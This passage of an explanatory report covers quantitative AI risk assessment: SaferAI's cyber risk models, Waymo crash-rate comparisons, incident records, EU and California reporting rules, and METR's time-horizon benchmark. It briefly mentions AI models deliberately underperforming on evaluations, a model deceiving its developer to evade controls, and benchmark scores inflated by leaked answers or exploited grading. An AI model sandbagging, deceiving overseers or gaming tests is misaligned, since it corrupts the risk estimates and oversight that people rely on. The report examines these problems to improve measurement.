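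Networks become unwieldy as they grow. A node that depends on five yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of 32 combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most detailed attempt to apply these methods to AI is a set of nine cyberattack models that SaferAI published in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built them in six steps, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

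1. They chose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives hundreds of possibilities. They kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and favoured attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
2. They divided each scenario into the same four factors as in the $20 million example. They then split the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK.
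3. They estimated a pre-AI baseline for each factor from crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports.
4. They chose benchmark scores as indicators of what an AI model can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 tasks based on real software flaws.
5. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
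6. They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network by Monte Carlo sampling.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a test of whether such reviews catch errors. The team secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is reassuring about that reviewer, who might still have missed a subtler alteration.

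The fifth step is the hardest. An expert might have to say how likely a criminal group would be to break into a small company if it had a model that could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder. The expert has to work out what else such a model could do and what difference that would make to a real criminal group. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with intervals and reasons, and then revise them. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

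Doing the same for all nine scenarios was impractical, so for the other eight the team used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity professionals. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the final step, each run of the simulation took all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This keeps each expert's related errors together, since someone who overestimates the number of attackers may well overestimate the damage too. Mixing one expert's estimate of attackers with another's estimate of damage would let those errors cancel and make the final range too narrow.

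### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs, because models could already write convincing personal messages and gather information about victims. In every scenario, the expected damage was higher with a model that could solve all the benchmark tasks than with the 2025 models. In some scenarios AI increased the damage mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

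The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would slow down skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent reduction came from the method, because some baselines had a long upper tail, meaning a small chance of very high values, and the simulated experts often replaced it with a narrower, more symmetrical range.

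Suppose the baseline for the damage from one attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $10 million. To average such estimates, the team added the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, then divided by six, which gives $2.4 million here. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of $0.8 million to $2 million, the average falls by almost half, to $1.3 million, even though the estimate was meant to show that AI makes attacks worse. The same effect could have reduced the increases in the other scenarios, so the count of "seven of nine" is less reliable than it looks.

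Human and simulated experts both made estimates in the small-business ransomware scenario, and their probabilities were within 6 percent of each other on average. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying two factors that are each 70 percent lower gives a product that is 91 percent lower, and in some cases the human experts' estimates of the total increase were more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

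The simulated experts were also more confident than the human experts, especially about more capable AI, where the human experts' ranges grew much wider. Five profiles given to one model may produce less variety than nine people with different careers. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that model can do everything the weaker one can.

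The human experts made odd estimates too. One estimated a factor's value with AI at a third of its baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison shows that the two kinds of expert differ but not which is more accurate. In the Active Site forecasts, it was the human experts who expected too much from AI.

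Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Even the comparisons need care, because all nine models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. If safeguards kept 80 percent of attackers from getting any help, the added damage would be about a fifth of the estimate. The "current" results describe AI systems from 2025. Once an AI system can solve every task in both benchmarks, the method produces the same estimate for it as for any stronger system.

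By 2026, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI had started to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and was working to add evidence from realistic hacking exercises and incident records. It was trying a more qualitative approach for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. It had not yet checked the cyber models against real incidents.

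### Do the numbers help?

The best argument for a risk model is that it lets people find where they disagree. Suppose one analyst expects $20 million in damage and another expects $200 million. If they only called the risk "moderate" and "severe", they couldn't tell why they differed. If they compare the factors in their estimates, they may find that they agree on everything except the number of attackers, which one puts at 100 and the other at 1,000. They can then look for evidence on that number. Developers can also see which safeguard would reduce the damage most, and evaluators can see which missing test would most narrow the range of estimates. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the estimated damage depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, which suggests that evaluators would learn more from realistic tests like BountyBench than from more puzzles like Cybench's.

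If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the damage stays level, the modellers have to explain why. But false precision is still a danger, and Touzet and colleagues warn of it even though they favour numbers. Adding detail can make it worse, because a model with 40 labelled factors looks more scientific than one with four but may be less accurate if the 36 extra estimates are guesses.

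A commenter on SaferAI's article asked whether experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. An expert estimating the total can allow for anything relevant, such as criminals taking up a newly profitable kind of attack, or companies spending more on defence as losses mount. A fixed formula leaves these reactions out. And if experts agree on every factor but disagree on the total, they must disagree about the formula, so the most important uncertainty is hidden in the model. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that experts facing a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. It cited research supporting dividing up estimates, but conceded that the studies were old and might not apply. It would like to try both methods and compare them. This seems right, because a large gap between the two totals would be a sign that the formula had left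 something out.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these difficulties, including missing scenarios. Nine models cover only part of cybercrime, and none covers an attack that nobody has thought of. So even if every estimate is right, their sum is a minimum for the total risk. A minimum can be enough to show that a risk is too high, or to choose between two safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

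Another problem is that most current risk models treat factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. In the $20 million example, the uncertainty is a factor of 4 if the errors are independent and a factor of 16 if they are fully correlated. Modelling the connections would help, but five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, and experts would have to estimate the strength of each connection with even less evidence than they have for the factors themselves. The workshop's participants saw this as a reason to keep models small.

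If poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance lowers an AI model's score, the estimates for every scenario will be too low, because they all depend on that score. Adding more scenarios doesn't correct this. Using language models to simulate experts raises a related concern, because the models are then helping to estimate how dangerous language models are. Jackson and colleagues would not rule out simulated experts, because few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack, but they want much more checking against human judgement and real outcomes.

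An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $100,000 each and the other costs $90 million. The average is still $1 million, so 20 successes a year give an expected $20 million in damage. But in about four years out of five the damage would be only $2 million, and in most of the others it would be about $92 million. SaferAI's ranges describe how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much damage varies from year to year. Somebody deciding how much insurance to require would need a curve showing the chance that damage exceeds any given amount, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

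Modellers cannot test a model of catastrophes against a record of catastrophes, but they can test parts of it. SaferAI hopes to use its models to predict the results of uplift trials before they take place, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's participants did. A model that failed such a test would need revision. Passing would justify some trust in its estimates of how much AI helps attackers, but not in its figures for the number of attackers or the damage they do.

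Analysts can also build several models with different structures and compare them. If one model estimates annual damage at $20 million and another at $200 million, neither figure is reliable enough to set a limit. But if both show that faster software updates would prevent more damage than staff training, a company can reasonably start with the updates. The agreement is weaker evidence if both models depend on the same nine experts or the same two benchmarks.

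## Records from systems in use

Evaluators use tests, trials and expert estimates to predict harm. Once a system is in use, they can count the harm that occurs under real conditions. But real users aren't assigned at random, and many harmful events go unrecorded.

To turn a count of harmful events into a risk, evaluators need a denominator, such as the number of miles driven, conversations held or people exposed. Fifty robotaxi crashes would be a far worse result over one million miles than over 100 million. Evaluators also need a reference point to judge whether the rate is high, such as how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

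### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are the best-developed case. Serious crashes are hard to miss, the cars log their mileage, and American states have long kept records of human drivers' crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published reductions imply these totals:

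| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

A smaller example shows how such intervals are calculated. Suppose a fleet has 5 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 15, a ratio of 0.33. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*. A fleet that averaged 1.6 crashes over that distance would have 5 or more only 2.5 percent of the time, and one that averaged 11.7 would have 5 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both limits by 15 gives an interval of 0.11 to 0.78 for the ratio. The fleet is probably safer than human drivers, but the reduction in crashes could be from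 22 to 89 percent.

This calculation treats the human rate as exact, which is reasonable as far as sampling uncertainty goes, because people drive billions of miles in these cities. The larger uncertainty is whether this is the right human rate to compare against.

### Adjusting the human rate

Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where Waymo drives and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crash rates also vary within a city. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and drive a tenth of their miles downtown. Their city average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that drives half its miles downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. If the fleet's own rate is 2, it is 17 percent below the city average but 50 percent below the rate for people driving in the same places.

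Waymo makes this adjustment by weighting the human crash rate in each small area by Waymo's mileage there. It also leaves out freeways and includes only passenger vehicles in the human data. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Waymo corrects separately for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that these make up 32 percent of all injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. The 32 percent is a national estimate with no uncertainty interval, and the true figure may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct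 for under-reporting of airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are on those outcomes.

Both sides of a comparison also have to count the same thing. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the robotaxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

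### Outside studies

Waymo has a stake in these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used the reports that companies must send NHTSA, which include bumps that an ordinary driver would not mention to the police. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

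Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes passed this test, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. With 64 crashes, the 95 percent interval for that reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent.

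That interval does not account for uncertainty about the researchers' judgements, which matter more. If 22 percent of Waymo's driverless crashes also passed the test, counting every report would give almost 300 crashes, compared with about 200 expected, and Waymo would look worse than human drivers.

The results also varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. This is plausible, because Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, and whether a crash caused an injury is less open to judgement.

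Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers, and injury claims 92 percent lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

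### Criticisms and replies

Critics say that the average human driver is too low a standard, and a Streetsblog USA headline calls it "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change current road safety, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but a careful driver cannot use it to decide whether to take one.

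Critics also point out that a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 167 fairly serious crashes of driverless cars and found that somebody was hurt in 28 percent of them, compared with 66 percent of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the robotaxi had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap in severity. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reply on driving ability, but empty miles still count in the denominator of its injury rate. If 40 percent of Waymo's miles were empty, its ratio for injury crashes would rise from 0.18 to 0.30 when measured per mile with a passenger.

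Robotaxis might also cause crashes by braking abruptly and getting hit from behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a rate 40 percent below the human rate, which counts against this possibility. But Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in rear-end collisions. Of its 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, where 169 were expected, and 15 were crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. If a stalled robotaxi makes two other drivers collide, the crash is not counted.

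Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that the data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than the data on human drivers. Jang notes that Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas its former competitor Cruise entered "remote", so a search for "none" finds 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Robotaxi companies also tow cars that cannot restart their software, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, reversing accidents looked ten times as common among robotaxis as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, there were none.

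The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. When a language model classified these crashes from the companies' descriptions, it identified only seven of them this way. Teoh and colleagues say that people cannot keep reading every description by hand as the fleets grow. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

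These objections are too small to overturn the main finding that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. That finding is an average across all the software versions Waymo has used, weighted towards recent ones. It is weaker evidence about the next version, or about a city with snow.

### Why deaths need more miles

Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately. Suppose a fleet crashes exactly half as often as human drivers. It takes about 16 expected crashes to show this, because 8 crashes instead of 16 gives an interval of 0.22 to 0.99, which only just excludes 1. The rarer the outcome, the further the fleet has to drive before people would have had 16:

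| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 4 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 10 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 76 million |
| Death | 0.01 (assumed) | 1.6 billion |

The assumed rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles is about right for the United States. At that rate, we would expect human drivers to have 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even a record of no fatal crashes would be weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, since human drivers would have none over that distance about 7 percent of the time.

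Researchers can partly fill this gap with simulations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is, and a reconstruction of human crashes cannot include a fatal mistake that only software would make.

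### Collections of AI incidents

Most AI systems have no record of use comparable to a mileage log. The best-known records of the harm they cause are collections of news stories. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. Incident 597, for example, groups 57 reports about fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school in October 2023. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to scan the world's news and group articles about the same event. It finds many more cases, but people check them less closely.

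According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Such a rise has at least three possible explanations. Each use of AI may have become more likely to cause harm. People may be using AI more, so that total harm grows while the risk per use stays the same. Or journalists may be covering a larger share of the harm. If 2,330 comparable incidents happened in each year, and the share that reached the database rose from 10 to 15.5 percent, the count would rise by about as much even though harm hadn't changed.

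Researchers could separate these explanations to some extent by dividing the count by a measure of use, or by counting only events that reporters rarely miss, such as deaths that lead to lawsuits. The collections are most useful for showing what kinds of harm occur. An analyst listing scenarios for a risk model can find real examples in them. But the share of incidents in each category is not a reliable estimate of its share of all harm, because the news is more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a wrongly rejected job application.

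### Japan's data breaches

Even a sharp rise in official reports can be hard to attribute to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com's staff, states that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of hacked personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose from about 10 to about 52.

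*Double Trouble* says many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, includes a table of the reports in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in personal data leaks through unauthorised access"). The table sorts them by month and by the number of people affected, and has no column for AI.

The number of reports also differs from the number of attacks. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same breach. One attack on a shared service can also affect many companies. In November, hackers broke into KARTE, a Japanese marketing service. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that about 2,200 companies suffered breaches as a result.

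Shared services have distorted Japanese figures before. JIPDEC, a body that certifies companies' handling of personal data, received 670 reports of hacking in one year and 346 the next. Its summary of the reports, *2024年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2025), explains that several companies had been using the same hacked system in the first year. Without those cases, the number of reports hardly changed between the two years.

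Double counting probably does not explain the whole rise in October. If 300 of the 830 reports came from a single attack, the other 530 would still be 33 a day, three times September's rate. Some companies may have found old breaches because the news prompted them to look, but a real increase in hacking seems likely.

It is harder to tell whether AI caused this. Investigators would have to show that the attackers used AI and that they would have failed or not tried without it. The regulator could learn more by having specialists check 100 randomly chosen reports for signs of automated attacks, such as thousands of different break-in attempts within minutes. But older automated tools leave some of the same traces.

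### What developers can see

A company that hosts its own model has better evidence, because it can examine what people ask the model to do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and that the model had done most of the work. The victims could hardly have found this out on their own. But developers don't have these records for models that people download and run themselves.

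Developers also know how many people use their systems, so they can calculate how common a problem is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant over a million people. The estimate indicates how many users might be at risk. Working out how many the chatbot helped or harmed would also require knowing what happened to them afterwards and what would have happened without the chatbot.

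Companies use software to find such conversations, and small error rates can distort the count when those conversations are rare. Suppose 1,500 in every million users show these signs. If the software finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it flags 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The company would report a rate of 0.23 percent when the true rate is 0.15 percent. It could correct this by having people review a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, but that would reduce users' privacy.

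Outsiders usually cannot check these figures, and a company can choose which ones to publish. This is one reason for laws that require reports.

### Duties to report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents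 to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries or deaths caused by losing control of a model or by the theft of its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). The office keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027.

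The European duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems applies once a company finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Companies will therefore have the same difficulty attributing harm as investigators in Japan, and they will have an incentive to conclude that their system was not responsible. Neither law requires a company to report how much people used the system along with each incident, and the American crash rules don't either.

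### Catastrophes that have not happened

Records are least informative about the worst risks. No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe, but by the rule for tests without failures, four years without one is compatible with a rate as high as three catastrophes every four years. That calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but each new generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not. The years when models were too weak to help anyone build a weapon are therefore almost no evidence about the risk from models that can.

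Near misses are more common than disasters and can provide an earlier warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the reactor partly melted. California's law requires AI developers to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls. The requirement applies if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

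## How a weak measurement method is tested and replaced

Evaluators cannot directly check their methods for measuring the worst risks because there is no record of catastrophes, and the methods also become less useful over time. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule anything out. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark on which leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score above 93 percent without cheating.

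Suppose a company treats a model as safe to release as long as it scores below human experts on a virology test. If a model outscores the experts, the test no longer supports the conclusion that it is safe, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either. The company then needs another way to assess the risk, and often no good one exists yet.

### A cycle for changing methods

Several provisions of NIST's MEASURE function deal with missing or doubtful metrics. They don't set out a procedure for replacing one, but they suggest a cycle of five steps:

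| Step | Closest NIST provision | What the step adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Record what nobody can measure yet | 1.1: document the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure | Nothing |
| Use a provisional method and label it as provisional | 3.2: consider ways of tracking risks that lack adequate metrics | The label |
| State what would validate a better method | 2.13: evaluate and document how well the metrics and testing processes work | Doing so beforehand |
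| Run both methods on the same systems | 1.2: regularly assess and update the metrics | The side-by-side comparison |
| Switch, rescore older systems where possible, and keep the old record | 1.2, and 4.3: document improvements and declines in performance | Rescoring and keeping the record |

Only the first step comes directly from NIST. The additions in the right-hand column are inferences, each with a practical reason. Readers may mistake an unlabeled stopgap for an established method. People who have spent a year building a test will be tempted to find that it works, so the criteria are set beforehand, as in a preregistered trial. Running both methods on the same systems shows whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the method.

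The rest of MEASURE 4 covers where evidence about a method should come from. NIST wants organisations to connect their measurements to the settings where people use the system, and to consult users and specialists. For example, a hospital's nurses may know that a chatbot with an excellent test score gives advice they have to correct every day.

### Four tests for a new method

A new method should give similar results when someone else applies it. It should also agree with independent methods and predict real outcomes, and its score should be hard to raise without improving the ability it measures.

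An audit from October 2026 shows how hard even the first two tests can be. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine entries on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on public benchmarks. They looked for ways an agent could have obtained the answers. Two of the researchers separately judged the same 117 points and agreed on 90 of them, or 77 percent. They agreed on whether a leak had occurred, and of what kind, for only four of the nine entries. The two then resolved their disagreements, but another pair of researchers might have reached different conclusions.

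Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether two models could reproduce the official solutions to a coding benchmark from memory. They wrote a program that searched the models' answers for exact lines from those solutions, and decided to rely on it only if human reviewers confirmed that it worked. The reviewers found five reproduced solutions among 79 answers. The program found one of the five and wrongly flagged two other answers, so Yang and colleagues left the question open. Without the review, they could have mistaken the program's misses for evidence that models rarely reproduce solutions.

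The standard did not set the share of reproduced solutions that the program had to catch. This made no difference because the program did so badly, but if it had caught four out of five, people could have disagreed about whether it passed. Five cases are also too few to validate a program. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program catches at least 80 percent of cases, reviewers would need 14 cases and the program would have to catch them all, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. At the rate in this sample, reviewers would have to read about 220 answers to find 14 cases.

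Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is accurate if they share a weakness. Two multiple-choice virology tests will probably agree even if neither measures practical help. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and a laboratory trial would be much better evidence, because the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

Checking whether a method predicts real outcomes is the most valuable test of it, and usually the slowest. When the outcome is a catastrophe, evaluators have to check the method against something easier to observe, such as the result of an uplift trial or how often a company's staff have to redo a model's work.

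Evaluators can test whether a measurement method resists gaming by trying to cheat it. If they can raise a model's score by giving it web access or exploiting the grading code, developers may do the same, deliberately or not. Yang and colleagues considered three routes by which answers could leak into each of the nine entries, and could not rule out any of the 27 combinations. They confirmed leaks in four entries, where test material had got into the agent's software or the grading process. They counted these separately because an open route shows only that a leak was possible. They recorded missing evidence as "unknown", not as proof that a route was closed.

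### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its *time horizon* in March 2025 and has had to replace its set of tasks twice since then. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

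METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α is the model's ability, and β is how steeply its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50 percent chance of success, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For an 80 percent chance, the left side is 1.39 and the horizon is 26 minutes. Someone could accurately describe this model as managing two-hour or half-hour tasks, depending on how often it has to succeed.

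The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates confidence intervals by resampling the tasks, the groups of related tasks and the runs. In an analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) notes that the intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and double their 80 percent horizons.

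In January 2026, METR moved to a second version of the method, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also switched to different testing software. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, a small difference given the uncertainty of the estimate. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

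METR also rescored 14 of its 33 models with the new tasks and software. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed special changes to run. These are four of the results, in minutes, with 95 percent intervals:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
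| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Most new estimates fell within the old intervals, but the estimates for weaker models moved down and those for stronger models moved up. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the estimated yearly growth in time horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It has kept the old estimates available next to the new ones, so anyone can see how much of the apparent speed-up came from the change of method.

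### How the time horizon saturated

The second version lasted only a few weeks. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but advises against taking the 12 hours literally.

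The interval is so wide because a model that completes nearly every task provides little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model completed three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 23 to 88 percent. METR's measurement for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

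The human times are another weakness. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals for time horizons by 14 percent. Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR's method is therefore more reliable for measuring how fast models are improving than for measuring how long a task a particular model can do. A safety threshold of, say, 40 hours would depend on the second, less reliable measurement.

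Even the growth in AI time horizons is hard to interpret as growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They don't dispute that measured time horizons have grown exponentially.

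The most serious doubt is whether the time horizon predicts performance in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general index of AI capability into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. Some of the staff's tasks may also have been impossible. But sampling uncertainty of a factor of two is too small to explain the gap.

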